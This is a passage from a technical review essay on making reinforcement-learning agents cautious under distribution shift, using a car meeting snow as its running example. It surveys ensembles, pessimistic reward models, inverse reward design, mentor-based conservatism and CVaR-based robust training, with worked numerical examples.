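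On familiar versions of the driving and pole tasks, the cautious agent did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no labels for catastrophes. It scores each plan by the worst half of its predicted returns, a form of conditional value at risk. This was less reliable. The running robot's reward fell to about 750, and the robotic hand dropped the balls more often than with no caution.

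Too much caution also caused collisions. When the researchers lowered β to 0.25, so that each network voted against a plan sooner, the car often did not make the turn, and sometimes it then hit other edges of the road that it had not encountered in training.

These results are better evidence about generalisation than the quadrotor experiments, but the change was an easier one to handle because car width had varied throughout training. The networks had already learned that cars differ in width and how that matters. The equivalent for snow would be to train on several levels of grip and test on a lower one. If grip never varied in training, the networks would have no examples from which to learn that it matters.

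### Speed and uncertainty in recent vehicles

Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026), in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, linked speed to uncertainty in a full-size off-road vehicle. They had found a direct penalty on uncertainty hard to tune, because uncertainty is always large at high speed and does no harm in an open field. Their vehicle instead predicts an ellipse of positions it might occupy at each moment of the next five seconds, and it is penalised where the ellipse overlaps an obstacle or unmapped ground. Driving slowly shrinks the ellipse, so the vehicle can go fast across a field but has to slow down for a gap between a tree and a ditch. Earlier software without this method had rolled the vehicle into the ditch in such a gap.

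A single factor scales the uncertainty and acts as a caution weight. In one run at each setting on the same 1.9 km of trail, the vehicle averaged 9.5 m/s with the factor at 2 and 10.75 m/s with it at 1. The comparison measures the factor's effect on speed, but not how much safer the slower drive was.

The vehicle does this by planning, like the robots of Kahn and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. A policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has no planner to recalculate the cost, so it has to learn when to slow down. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) studied such a policy in the CARLA simulator. The agent had to drive 150 m behind cars that braked periodically. Its reward favoured speed, especially early in the drive, and penalised failures such as collisions. The researchers deleted some of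 the surrounding cars from the agent's view.

An agent with no information about the deletions learned to drive defensively. Under the same reward formula, an agent with an extra input that identified the current kind of deletion could limit its caution to the moments when its view was unreliable. It still took account of the risk, but generally finished sooner.

That input was always correct, however, and the agent had practised with every kind of deletion. A real car would have to estimate its uncertainty, and the quality of the estimate depends on the method. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) compared three networks that classify the track ahead of a small autonomous racing car, for example as straight or as a hard left turn. It tested them on 268 confusing images absent from the training data, such as fallen or randomly placed cones. An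 ordinary network tended to remain confident. A random-set network, which can assign belief to a group of classes instead of choosing one, gave clearly higher uncertainty on the confusing images than on normal ones. It was also the most accurate on normal images, at 75.5% against 67.9% for the ordinary network. The car's controller lowers its requested speed when the random-set network's uncertainty is high. An engineer set this rule, so the caution doesn't depend on what a policy has learned from its reward.

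### When the networks agree and are wrong

Gibson and colleagues' vehicle had a problem similar to the dry-road car's on snow. Leaving a grove of trees, it accelerated into a muddy field and slid several times, at one point moving sideways at about 5 m/s. Its motion model did not use the ground's appearance, so its predictions did not distinguish mud from firm soil. The predicted uncertainty widened sideways only after the vehicle began sliding, which kept it from hitting any obstacles.

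This vehicle used a network that predicted the size of its own errors, rather than an ensemble. Gibson and colleagues describe this prediction as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty only. Kahn and colleagues had warned that such a network might not give high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, because it learns about errors only from its training data, so they preferred ensembles. But an ensemble would not have helped if all its networks had lacked the same information. Training each network on a different resample doesn't solve this, because information missing from the data is missing from every resample.

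When all the networks agree exactly, the spread in the formula is zero, so the weight w has no effect. Suppose every network outputs −3 on a snowy road where the true probability of a collision is 0.5. The car computes a collision probability of 0.05 and continues at 50 km/h. With the correct probability, the simple linear model would have chosen a speed below 5 km/h.

*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, 2026) describes a driving policy trained in a highway simulator. The policy received data on its own car and the four nearest vehicles, and in the hardest setting each vehicle had a 50% chance of disappearing from the data at every step. Five networks predicted the next observation, and their disagreement determined how closely the policy had to imitate a teacher that could see everything. The disagreement served as a warning of unfamiliar conditions, though it did not control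 the car's speed.

The warning faded within about 3,000 of the 50,000 training steps, even though half the traffic was invisible. Haklidir attributes this to the simulator representing hidden vehicles as zeros, both in the networks' inputs and in the observations they had to predict. The networks' predictions could therefore agree on the visible traffic without reflecting that any was missing, which Haklidir calls "observability blindness". A fixed schedule that steadily reduced the imitation, with no ensemble, scored better on average (116.5 against 89.2).

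The study is small, with three runs per method in the hardest setting. The warning also faded at least as quickly when few vehicles were hidden, so the fading alone doesn't prove the explanation. The argument still applies to any ensemble that learns to predict only what its own sensors detect. If a car's speed depended on disagreement among such networks, the car could enter fog and not slow down because the networks still agreed. Haklidir proposes using simulator data to train the networks to predict the full scene, including hidden vehicles, but has not tested this.

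Research on image classifiers also gives reasons to doubt that disagreement between networks is a reliable measure of uncertainty. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that disagreement was a poor way to detect out-of-distribution images for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Demonstrations of the common view that networks diverge as inputs move away from the training data tend to use small, artificial datasets. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) found that calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, deteriorated as disagreement rose and was markedly worse on images from a different dataset. A designer who converts disagreement into a collision probability therefore risks the largest errors in the conditions where an accurate estimate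 matters most.

An ensemble may do better at predicting collisions from simple inputs than at classifying photographs, and a designer can check this before relying on it. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines average wrong agreement, which compares every pair of networks on every test image and gives the share of comparisons in which both make the same mistake. Five networks form ten pairs, so three images give 30 comparisons, and 12 shared mistakes give a score of 0.4. For a car, the designer could count how often the networks agree that a road is clear just before a crash, using conditions kept out of training, though the count would cover only the conditions the designer thought to include.

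Even an ensemble that predicts collisions perfectly cannot detect when the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agents did. Detecting this would require uncertainty about the reward itself.

A flat speed penalty does not depend on the networks, so it still slows the car when they are all wrong. A designer could keep a small flat penalty as a minimum and increase it as the networks disagree more. The quadrotor experiments suggest that a constant penalty strong enough to provide safety alone reduces performance considerably, but they used it in place of disagreement and did not combine the two.

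## Allowing for more than one reading of the reward in new situations

The robots' ensembles predicted collisions, and the designers had already set the penalty for a collision. An agent can also be uncertain about the reward itself. It observes rewards only in situations that occur during training, and many reward functions can match those rewards exactly but differ in other situations.

A car trained on a simulated road with a ditch on each side might encounter obstacles only in the ditches, and lose points when it hits one. This experience fits both a reward function that penalises hitting obstacles anywhere and one that penalises hitting them only in ditches. More training on the same road can't distinguish the two. If an obstacle then appears on the road itself, the best policy is to avoid it under the first function and to drive straight over it under the second. CoinRun had a similar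 ambiguity between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

An agent that learns a single reward model ends up with one of these functions more or less by chance, and then maximises it. It can instead keep many candidates and choose behaviour that performs acceptably even under the unfavourable ones.

### Planning against the least favourable reward models

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, took this approach. (They first posted the work in 2021, and their opening example is a self-driving car that meets snow for the first time.)

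Their agent first trains 2,000 networks to predict the reward in familiar situations. All of them learn from the same data, but each starts from different random weights and receives the data in a different order. In a new situation the agent gets no rewards at all, so it works out a policy from these reward models alone:

1. Draw N of the models at random, for example 20.
2. Score the current policy under each of them, keep the k models that give it the lowest scores, and average those k.
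3. For each action, calculate how much more it would have earned than the current policy under that average. Add the difference to a running total for the action, which measures how much the agent should regret not having chosen it.
4. Set the new policy to choose each action with a probability proportional to its total, ignoring negative totals.
5. Repeat with N fresh models. The experiments used 100 rounds.

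The lower the ratio of k to N, the more cautious the agent. If k equals N, the agent plans for the average model. If it uses only the worst of 20 models, written 1-of-20, it plans for roughly the worst 5% of models, which is close to the conditional value at risk at that level.

An agent can be made cautious by having it plan for the worst case across several reward models. Suppose four models predict the reward for each possible response to an image unlike anything they were trained on. Two predict 0.9 for answering "1", another predicts 0.6 for "7", and the last predicts 0.6 for "0". Each predicts 0 for every other digit and 0.25 for asking for help. Answering "1" has the highest average reward, 0.45, so an agent that plans for the average gives that answer, even though two of the models predict a reward of 0 for it. The agent could instead choose at random among the three digits, but even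 the best mixture guarantees an expected reward of only 0.225. Asking for help guarantees 0.25, so an agent that plans for the worst case asks for help.

### Asking for help with unfamiliar images

The first task of Mohammedalamen and colleagues is a full-sized version of this example. The agent sees an image and chooses one of eleven actions. It trains on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, earning 1 for naming the right digit, 0 for naming a wrong one, and always 0.25 for the eleventh action. The researchers interpret the eleventh action as asking for help, but it is only a number to the agent. They then tested the agent on images of clothing and letters and counted how often it chose that action.

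| Unfamiliar images | 1-of-20, planned for each image separately | 1-of-20, planned for all images together | Greedy policy based on a single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 89% | 29% | under 2% |
| Letters | 68% | 6% | about 1% |

The greedy policy almost never asks, because asking earns little reward and the policy chooses a digit instead whenever any one of the ten has a higher predicted reward.

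The 89% result comes from an agent that plans afresh for each image. A single policy prepared for a range of unfamiliar conditions was much less cautious. An agent planning for one image can pick the models that are most pessimistic about that image, but an agent planning for thousands of images together has to pick the models with the lowest average reward across all of them. A model that predicts no reward for calling a boot a "5" may predict a high reward for calling a shirt an "8", and averaging then cancels out much of the pessimism.

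With separate planning, the cautious 1-of-20 policy gave up only about 2% of the available reward on familiar digits. It named 96.9% of the test digits correctly and asked for help on 2.8%, while the policy that planned for the average model named 99.4% correctly and almost never asked for help.

These results depend on the reward for asking for help. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues raised it to 0.5, the cautious agents asked for help with almost every unfamiliar image, but the 1-of-20 policy also asked on 7.6% of familiar digits. With a reward of 0.1, that policy almost never asked about digits, but it also asked less often about unfamiliar images. The agent learns which action is safe, but the designer still provided a safe action and chose its reward.

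Another task removes the safe action, leaving only the ten digits as answers. A correct answer of digit a earns a + 1 points, while a wrong one loses (a + 2)/9. Answering "0" wins 1 point or loses 0.22, and answering "9" wins 10 or loses 1.22. For someone guessing blindly, every answer has the same expected value of −0.1, so the low digits are just smaller bets. On images of clothing, the more cautious policies chose lower digits on average. Nobody had labelled those answers as safe, so a detector of unfamiliar images would have had no designated action to trigger.

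In a third task, an extra input indicates whether help is available. Asking for help earns 0.05 if it is available and loses 1.22 if it isn't. On images of clothing, the cautious policies asked for help much more often than the others when it was available, and otherwise made small bets. Caution reduced performance on familiar digits more this time. With help available, the 1-of-20 policy answered only 84% correctly when planning for each image, against 99% for the average-case policy. It asked for help on another 10%, and some of its wrong answers were probably small bets on images that most of the models could recognise.

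### Too little data removes the caution

We might expect an agent with less experience to be more careful, since its models should differ more. Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested this by repeating the first task with 1%, 10% and 100% of the digits. They added random noise to the rewards so that the agent could no longer learn the reward for the help action from a single example.

With 1% of the data, or 600 images, making the agent more pessimistic did not make it more cautious about unfamiliar images, but did make it less accurate on familiar digits. The 1-of-20 policy got 87% of these right, compared with 96% for the average-case policy. With 10% of the data, caution increased with pessimism, even more strongly than with the full dataset.

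To act cautiously, the agent needs to be confident about the reward for at least one action. It asks for help because all its models agree that asking gives a reward of 0.25, whatever the image. In the 2021 version, Mohammedalamen and colleagues explained that training usually favours small weights, so each network learns to ignore the image and output a constant for an action whose reward never changes. With 600 noisy examples, the networks have not learned this yet, so they disagree about the help action as well as the digits, and asking for help no longer looks safe.

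A car that is uncertain about snow will drive cautiously only if it has also learned from experience that driving slowly or stopping has predictable results.

### Obstacles move from the ditch to the road

The last task is the simulated road, a small grid with two lanes in the middle and a ditch on either side. The car can accelerate, brake, keep its speed or change lane to the left or right. Its speed ranges from 0 to 3 spaces per step, but it can see only two spaces ahead, so at full speed it enters a space it could not see when the step began. The car earns 1 point for each space it moves forward. It loses 2 points for each ditch space it crosses, and 2 points multiplied by its speed when it hits an obstacle.

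In training, obstacles appear only in the ditches, so the best policy is to stay on the road at full speed. In the test, they can also appear on the road. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 reward models on the training version and planned with the worst 1, 2, 4, 5, 10 or 20 of 20 models.

The more pessimistic policies drove more slowly on the new road. They hit fewer obstacles, and at lower speeds. The policies that planned for the average model drove at full speed almost all the time, as they had in training.

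All these policies had the same reward models and differed only in how they used them. The models all predict that fast driving on the road earns points, because training showed this constantly. Their predictions differ for an obstacle on the road, because only some models carry the penalty over from the ditch. If one model in ten does, the average predicted penalty for hitting an obstacle at full speed is 0.6 points. Changing lane loses 1 point, because the car moves forward one space less that step, so the average-case policy drives over the obstacle. The models that carry the penalty over predict a loss of 6 points, so a policy that plans for those models changes lane. Slowing down before an obstacle is visible can also help that policy, since at speed 3 an obstacle can appear too late to avoid.

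This is direct evidence that caution about the reward can change driving in conditions that training never included. However, the test was favourable, because the car had already lost points for hitting obstacles and only their location was new. The reward also penalised faster collisions more heavily, so it already indicated that speed is dangerous. Mohammedalamen and colleagues describe their method as free of task-specific safety information, which is true of the algorithm, but the reward in this task supplied some.

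The researchers also deliberately left the true reward for the new road undefined and judged the behaviour by whether it looked cautious. The experiment therefore can't show whether the slower driving was worth the lost distance.

### What the reward models leave out

Pessimism only helps if at least some of the models penalise the danger. If 10% of the models penalise obstacles on the road, a random sample of 20 includes at least one such model 88% of the time. If only 1% do, that falls to 18%, and in most rounds the agent plans as if the danger did not exist. Chance differences between the networks are not guaranteed to produce the relevant reading of the reward.

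A cautious policy may not ask for help when something unfamiliar closely resembles something familiar, because none of the models predicts a low reward. In the digit task, the most cautious policy usually asked for help with letters, but it tended to read o, s and z as digits because they look like 0, 5 and 2. The same problem could arise in driving with black ice, which looks much like wet asphalt.

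Because of the same weakness, this method probably would not have corrected the CoinRun agents. In principle, an agent with models for both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" could fetch the coin and then carry on to the end. But if Trinh and colleagues are right that the network never represented the coin, an ensemble of similar networks might contain 2,000 versions of "reach the end" and none of "reach the coin".

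Another limitation of Mohammedalamen and colleagues' method is that it assumes the agent knows exactly how its actions change the world and is uncertain only about the reward. When a car drives on snow, its designers know that collisions are bad, but the car doesn't know how far it will slide. The method could respond to the road's new appearance but not to the loss of grip. Mohammedalamen and colleagues call known transitions a strong assumption and report that relaxing it is hard, because a sound policy may then have to depend on everything that has happened so far.

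The method is also tabular, meaning it stores a separate entry for every possible state, and it recalculates the policy's exact value in every round. This is feasible for a small grid and for the images, where each image requires a single decision that doesn't affect the next. A car with a camera has far too many states, though Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that networks could replace the table, as they have in related algorithms for games.

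They do prove that their method approaches the best cautious policy as the number of rounds T increases. With high probability, the best policy found so far falls short of it by at most

2U√A / ((1 − γ)√T)

plus a term for the random sampling. Here U is the largest possible size of a reward and A is the number of actions. In the driving task A is 5 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so after 100 rounds this comes to about 45U. Returns in the proof are scaled to lie between −U and U, so no policy can fall short by more than 2U, and the bound guarantees nothing at that point. It takes about 20 million rounds to bring the first term down to 0.1U. The better evidence that 100 rounds were enough is that the policies' scores levelled off quickly.

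### Treating the written reward as evidence

Mohammedalamen and colleagues rely on chance differences between networks to produce more than one reading of the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead derives the readings from the assumption that a designer imagines certain conditions and adjusts the reward until it produces good behaviour there. The written reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants only in those conditions.

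They considered rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as the number of squares of grass or dirt that a robot crosses. Let w be the weights the designer really wants and w̃ the weights the designer wrote down. Let φ(w̃) be the amounts of each feature that an agent collects in the training environment when it maximises w̃. The assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training:

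P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(λ w·φ(w̃))

The number λ expresses how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then turns the written reward into a probability for each possible intention:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(λ w·φ(w̃)) / Σ exp(λ w·φ(w′))

The sum runs over all the rewards w′ that the designer could have written instead.

If the training environment contains no lava, the agent crosses zero squares of it whatever reward the designer writes. The weight for lava is therefore multiplied by zero in both the numerator and the sum, and drops out of the formula. If the agent's initial beliefs about the different weights were independent, it learns nothing about lava from the written reward, even if that reward gives lava a weight of zero, which a literal agent would treat as an instruction.

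The agent then samples several sets of weights and chooses the route with the best worst-case score. For example, the short route to a target might cross 6 squares, 2 of them lava, while a detour crosses 10 squares of dirt. The agent loses 1 point per square. If lava is no worse than dirt, it loses 6 points on the short route and 10 on the detour. If it loses another 10 points for each square of lava, the short route's total loss rises to 26. A worst-case planner takes the detour, and loses 4 points more than it had to if the lava was harmless. In gridworld experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, agents that planned this way entered lava much less often than agents that took the written reward literally.

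Planning for the worst case across several sets of reward weights works only if their scores share a common reference point. Adding 100 points to every outcome under one set changes no decision made using that set alone, but it may stop that set from ever being the worst case.

Inverse reward design has an advantage over the ensemble because its uncertainty about lava doesn't depend on one of the networks happening to get lava right. But the agent needs a feature for lava, or at least a way to tell that the ground is something new. It will also avoid harmless new things, such as fresh paint on the road, as readily as dangerous ones, unless its prior beliefs distinguish them.

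Planning for the worst case is also less suited to producing slow driving than to choosing a route. If the unknown weight applies to each metre of snow, the car may take another road or stay at home, but a fixed penalty per metre won't make it slow down once it sets off. The uncertain penalty has to grow with speed to produce slow driving, as the collision penalty did in the road task.

### When two sources of reward conflict

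A designer may have more than one source of evidence about the right reward for a car, such as a written formula and a reward inferred from how people drive. The usual way to combine two sources is to multiply their probabilities, which works badly when one source rests on a false assumption.

Suppose the written formula implies a speed penalty with a weight of about 1, and the human drivers' behaviour implies a weight of about 5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both estimates are normal distributions, multiplying them gives a weight of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.35. The combined estimate is less uncertain than either original, yet it is centred on a value that is extremely unlikely under both, four standard deviations from the mean of each. The agent should have become less certain because its sources disagreed.

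Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) argued in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* that an agent whose sources of reward information conflict should consider a broader range of possible rewards. Their method, multitask inverse reward design, infers which rewards could explain the behaviour of a hypothetical agent that follows one source's reward part of the time and the other's the rest of the time. The resulting range includes the rewards from both sources and compromises between them.

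The idea was tested only in a toy environment, where every method tried had to trade caution against usefulness. A very broad range of possible rewards protects the agent if either source is wrong, but it also discards information when both are nearly right. For the car, a range that includes very high penalties for speed could make staying parked the best worst-case choice.

### Leaving unprecedented actions to a mentor

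Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, went further and let the agent be uncertain about how the world responds to its actions as well as about the reward. Their agent considers many world models, each predicting both observations and rewards. It ranks the models by their probability given its experience and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen level β. It then picks the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. Raising β admits more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

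An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, such as a person or an older policy known to be safe. At each step the agent can let the mentor act instead.

Their main theorem is that if β is high enough, then with a probability as close to 1 as the designer wants, the agent will not cause an event that has never happened before. The designer does not have to list the events in advance. The idea behind the proof is that for any event that has never happened, such as the car leaving a bridge, the true model of the world has a near-copy that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Experience so far can't favour the true model over the copy, because their predictions have always been the same. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, zero forever is the worst possible outcome, so an agent that takes the copy seriously will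 not cause the event.

For the agent to take the copy seriously, its collection has to include the true model and the near-copies, and β has to be high enough to admit them. If the copy starts out a thousand times less probable than the true model, and experience has ruled out nearly every other model, β has to be about 0.999. Events that take longer to describe generally have less probable copies and need a still higher β.

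The theorem applies to unprecedented events, whether or not they are harmful. Driving on snow is unprecedented for a car from a dry region, so the mentor would have to do it first. Once the mentor has done so, the guarantee no longer rules out the agent driving on snow. If the mentor has also crashed there, crashing is no longer unprecedented, and the agent avoids it only because its models predict a low reward.

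The designer gives up performance. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its mentor, but not that it does better. They also prove that the chance of its asking the mentor at any given step falls to zero. A higher β lets more models rule out a plan, so the agent has less room to improve on the mentor. The agent is also a mathematical ideal, which would need far more computing power than any real machine has.

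*Learning When Not to Learn* (2026) studies what an agent can achieve without a mentor. In each round the agent sees an input and either abstains, which always earns zero, or runs an existing policy, whose reward has an upper limit but can be arbitrarily bad. The proposed algorithm runs the policy only within a trusted region of inputs, and only where the evidence has not already shown that doing so is harmful. Its total loss compared with the best possible choices grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

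The guarantee requires similar inputs to have similar rewards, and every input to come from the same distribution. Both conditions are doubtful for a car in winter. Grip can change sharply when the temperature drops by a degree or two, and the first snowfall changes the distribution. A car in moving traffic also has no equivalent of abstaining for a reward of zero, because stopping in the middle of the road can cause a crash.

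## Optimising for bad outcomes instead of the average

The pessimistic agents of Mohammedalamen and colleagues and of Cohen and Hutter dealt with uncertainty about which reward function or model of the world was correct. Even with the correct reward function and model, an agent would still face chance, since the same drive can end safely one day and in a crash the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over these outcomes. A designer can instead keep the same reward function and train the policy to do well in the worst outcomes.

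### A choice between fast and slow

Suppose a car can drive a route fast or slowly. A fast drive returns 10 points, but with probability 0.05 the car crashes and the return is −50. A slow drive always returns 6. On average, driving fast is better:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 7

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of fast drives consists of the crashes, which are 5% of all drives, and an equal number of ordinary drives:

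(0.05 × (−50) + 0.05 × 10) / 0.1 = −20

Driving slowly has a CVaR of 6 at every level. An agent that maximises the average drives fast, while one that maximises CVaR at 10% drives slowly.

A common shorthand defines CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the α-quantile, and it goes wrong here. The 10% quantile of fast driving is 10, every return is at or below 10, and so the shorthand gives 7, the plain average. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, use the shorthand but note that it fails when a single return at the quantile has a probability of its own. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, use a definition that works in both cases. For returns it reads

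CVaR(Z) = max over w of [ w − E[max(w − Z, 0)] / α ]

where Z is the return, E is the average and w is a threshold. With w at 10, the shortfall is 60 points in 5% of drives, or 3 on average, and the formula gives 10 − 3/0.1 = −20.

For any α of at least 0.05, the CVaR of driving fast is 10 − 3/α. It equals 6 when α is 0.75, so the agent prefers to drive slowly once it ignores more than the best quarter of outcomes.

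Raising the crash penalty would have the same effect in this example. A crash loses 60 points compared with a good drive, and CVaR at 10% in effect multiplies that loss by ten. With CVaR, the designer doesn't have to name the harmful events, because the calculation selects them by their total return. But CVaR stops changing once crashes fill the whole tail. A policy that crashes on 10% of drives and one that crashes on 50% both have a CVaR of −50 at the 10% level.

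### The same number as an average in a worse world

CVaR can also be written in a second form, known as its dual. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give it as

CVaR(Z) = min over ξ of E[ξZ], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

Here ξ multiplies the probability of each outcome, and the condition E[ξ] = 1 makes the new probabilities sum to 1. CVaR at level α is therefore the lowest average return possible when no outcome's probability is multiplied by more than 1/α.

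At α = 0.1, the worst such world raises the crash probability tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, and fast driving averages −20, as before. At α = 0.75, where the choice switched, the largest multiplier is 4/3, so the crash probability rises to 0.067 and fast driving averages exactly 6.

If no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely in the real world as in the simulator, a policy's average return in the real world is at least its CVaR at level α in the simulator. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore maximises this lower bound. This is the clearest formal reason to expect that risk aversion in training can protect a policy under distribution shift.

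Chow and colleagues proved a version for sequences of actions, in which CVaR equals the expected result under the worst modelling errors that a fixed budget allows. Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACREL*, turned this into a game between the agent and an adversary:

1. The adversary starts each episode with a budget of 1/α.
2. At each step it may multiply the probabilities of the possible next states, but by no more than its current budget.
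3. The environment draws the next state from the altered probabilities.
4. The adversary's budget is divided by the multiplier of the state that occurred.

At the equilibrium of this game, the agent's policy maximises CVaR at level α.

The budget covers the whole episode, so a change that affects every step uses it up quickly. If a bad outcome needs an unlucky event at each of 100 steps, a budget of 10 allows each event to become only 2.3% more likely. A single patch of ice may fit within such a budget, but snow along the entire route could easily exceed it. The guarantee would then no longer apply, though the policy may still perform well.

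Because the adversary's budget changes during a drive, the best speed on the same stretch of road can depend on what happened earlier. Suppose that 5% of drives begin with a skid so bad that all of these drives belong to the worst tenth. The adversary multiplies the probability of a skid by ten, which leaves a budget of 1 after a skid, so the best policy then maximises the plain average for the rest of the drive. If the car doesn't skid, the budget grows to 19 and the best policy becomes more cautious. Godbout and colleagues consider only policies that ignore this history, and such policies may fall short of the best possible CVaR.

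### Where the protection stops

An outcome with zero probability in training still has zero probability after CVaR multiplies it by ten. If the simulator contains no crashes, fast driving always returns 10, so its CVaR is 10 at every level and the agent drives fast. Similarly, CVaR would not increase the margin of the car that learned on dry roads to keep 28 m clear and never crashed at that distance.

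The method also needs chance. If each way of driving always produces the same return, CVaR equals the average, because there is no aleatoric uncertainty to be averse to. (Planning for the worst k of N reward models still works in this case, since the models can disagree about a world without chance.)

CVaR is more useful when a danger appears in training, but only rarely. If 1% of training drives take place on snow and have the worst returns, an agent that maximises CVaR at 10% learns as if 10% of drives were on snow. However, episodes with low returns that the agent can't improve can take the place of ones it could learn from. Suppose the road is blocked in 10% of drives, and the return is then −60 whatever the car does. Those drives make up the worst tenth whether the car drives fast or slowly, so both policies have a CVaR of −60 and training favours neither. Abdel Sadek and colleagues'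 maze agents had a similar problem when trained on the levels with the lowest returns.

Mistakes about probabilities also matter more. If the agent estimates the crash probability as 0.04 instead of 0.05, its estimate of the average return is off by 0.6 points, but its estimate of CVaR at 10% is off by 6. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) has the same factor of 1/α in its bound on the error from a learned model of the environment. The smaller α is, the more data the agent needs about the rarest events.

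*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, argues that CVaR gives little information about which changes in the environment are plausible. It describes an alternative, the Wasserstein ball, which allows probability to move from one outcome to another instead of rescaling it. In the simplest version, the designer limits the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves. Suppose a car on dry roads always stops 2 m short of an obstacle. Rescaling cannot produce a collision from that experience. With a limit of 3 m, the car could always slide 3 m further, or slide 30 m further one time in ten, and it can hit the obstacle in either case. The designer still has to choose the limit, which for snow means guessing how much further the car might slide.

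### Disturbed motors and longer poles

An early way to get around the limits of reweighting was to train against an adversary. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), a second agent learned to disturb a simulated robot by applying forces, which can put the robot in positions it would not otherwise reach. The researchers trained the robot with standard physics, then tested it with different combinations of robot mass and ground friction. For most combinations, it earned clearly more reward than a robot trained without an adversary.

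Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020) tested CVaR itself in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. They used distributional reinforcement learning, in which a network learns the whole spread of possible returns, not just the average. For each state and action, the network produced 51 sample returns. The researchers discarded the best ones and trained the policy to raise the average of the rest.

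The experiments used three simulated walking robots, each with a reward for moving forward and, according to the paper, a large penalty for falling. The tests added random noise to the robots' motor forces at four levels, including zero, with 1,000 episodes for each of five training runs.

On the first robot, every risk-averse policy beat the ordinary one at every noise level, even with no noise. On the second, the best policy had trained on the worst 90% of returns, which is only mild risk aversion. On the third, the best policy had trained on the worst half. The best level of risk aversion therefore varied from robot to robot, and it was identified from test results that a designer facing an unknown shift doesn't have. Motor noise is also a different kind of change from a slippery floor, and *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library for comparing such methods, warns that robustness to one kind of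 shift does not necessarily extend to others.

Noorani and colleagues changed the physics instead. They replaced the average return with an exponential criterion,

J = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], which for small β is about E[R] + (β/2) Var[R]

where R is the return and Var its variance. A negative β makes the agent averse to risk and a positive β makes it seek risk. In the choice between fast and slow driving, the agent switches to slow at a β of about −0.01.

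This criterion also has a dual form, which penalises the adversary for changing the probabilities rather than capping how much more likely an outcome can become. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the test world's divergence from the training world is ε, a risk-averse policy's average return there is at least J − ε/|β|. The divergence is infinite if the test world contains an outcome that was impossible in training, so the bound guarantees nothing in exactly the case where reweighting fails.

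The main task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. The agents trained with a pole length of 0.5 and were then tested on lengths from 0.2 to 0.8, over ten independent training runs. Average returns were similar at the training length. At other lengths, the ordinary agent's worst results deteriorated quickly, while the risk-averse agents stayed stable over a wider range.

The risk-seeking agents also did better than the ordinary ones, though only slightly with one of the two learning algorithms. If caution were the whole explanation, seeking risk should have made performance worse. Noorani and colleagues suggest that emphasising good outcomes can speed up learning, and that the exponential formula makes the updates less noisy whether β is positive or negative. So some of the improvement probably comes from better training. The risk-averse agents still did best, so caution may explain the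 rest.

The result was weaker on the second task, swinging up a two-link pendulum. The agents trained with a first link of length 1.0 and were then tested on lengths from 0.7 to 1.3. With one algorithm the pattern was the same as for the pole, but with the other the risk-averse agent was more robust only to small changes in length.

Risk aversion helped with the pole even though the cart's physics involves no chance. These policies choose their actions partly at random, and the starting position varies, so a risk-averse agent has a reason to avoid positions from which one wrong move is hard to correct. This habit could also help with a longer pole, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

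### Training on generated bad luck

Foffano and colleagues built the dual form directly into training. Their agent learns a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise step by step into a complete imaginary episode. A second network predicts each episode's return and steers the diffusion model towards episodes with low returns. A limit on the steering is meant to keep any episode from becoming more than 1/α times as likely as before. The policy then trains on these unlucky but believable episodes.

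PPO is a standard learning algorithm. The agents trained for 1.5 million steps with fixed physics. Before any change to the physics, their average returns were as follows:

| Task | PPO | PPO with a CVaR constraint | Diffusion model, unsteered | Diffusion model, steered to bad episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,999 | 2,596 | 3,347 | 3,280 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,408 | 2,173 | 3,879 | 4,126 |
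| Walker | 1,894 | 2,164 | 3,489 | 4,358 |
| Reacher | −5.2 | −6.1 | −4.5 | −4.0 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 980 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

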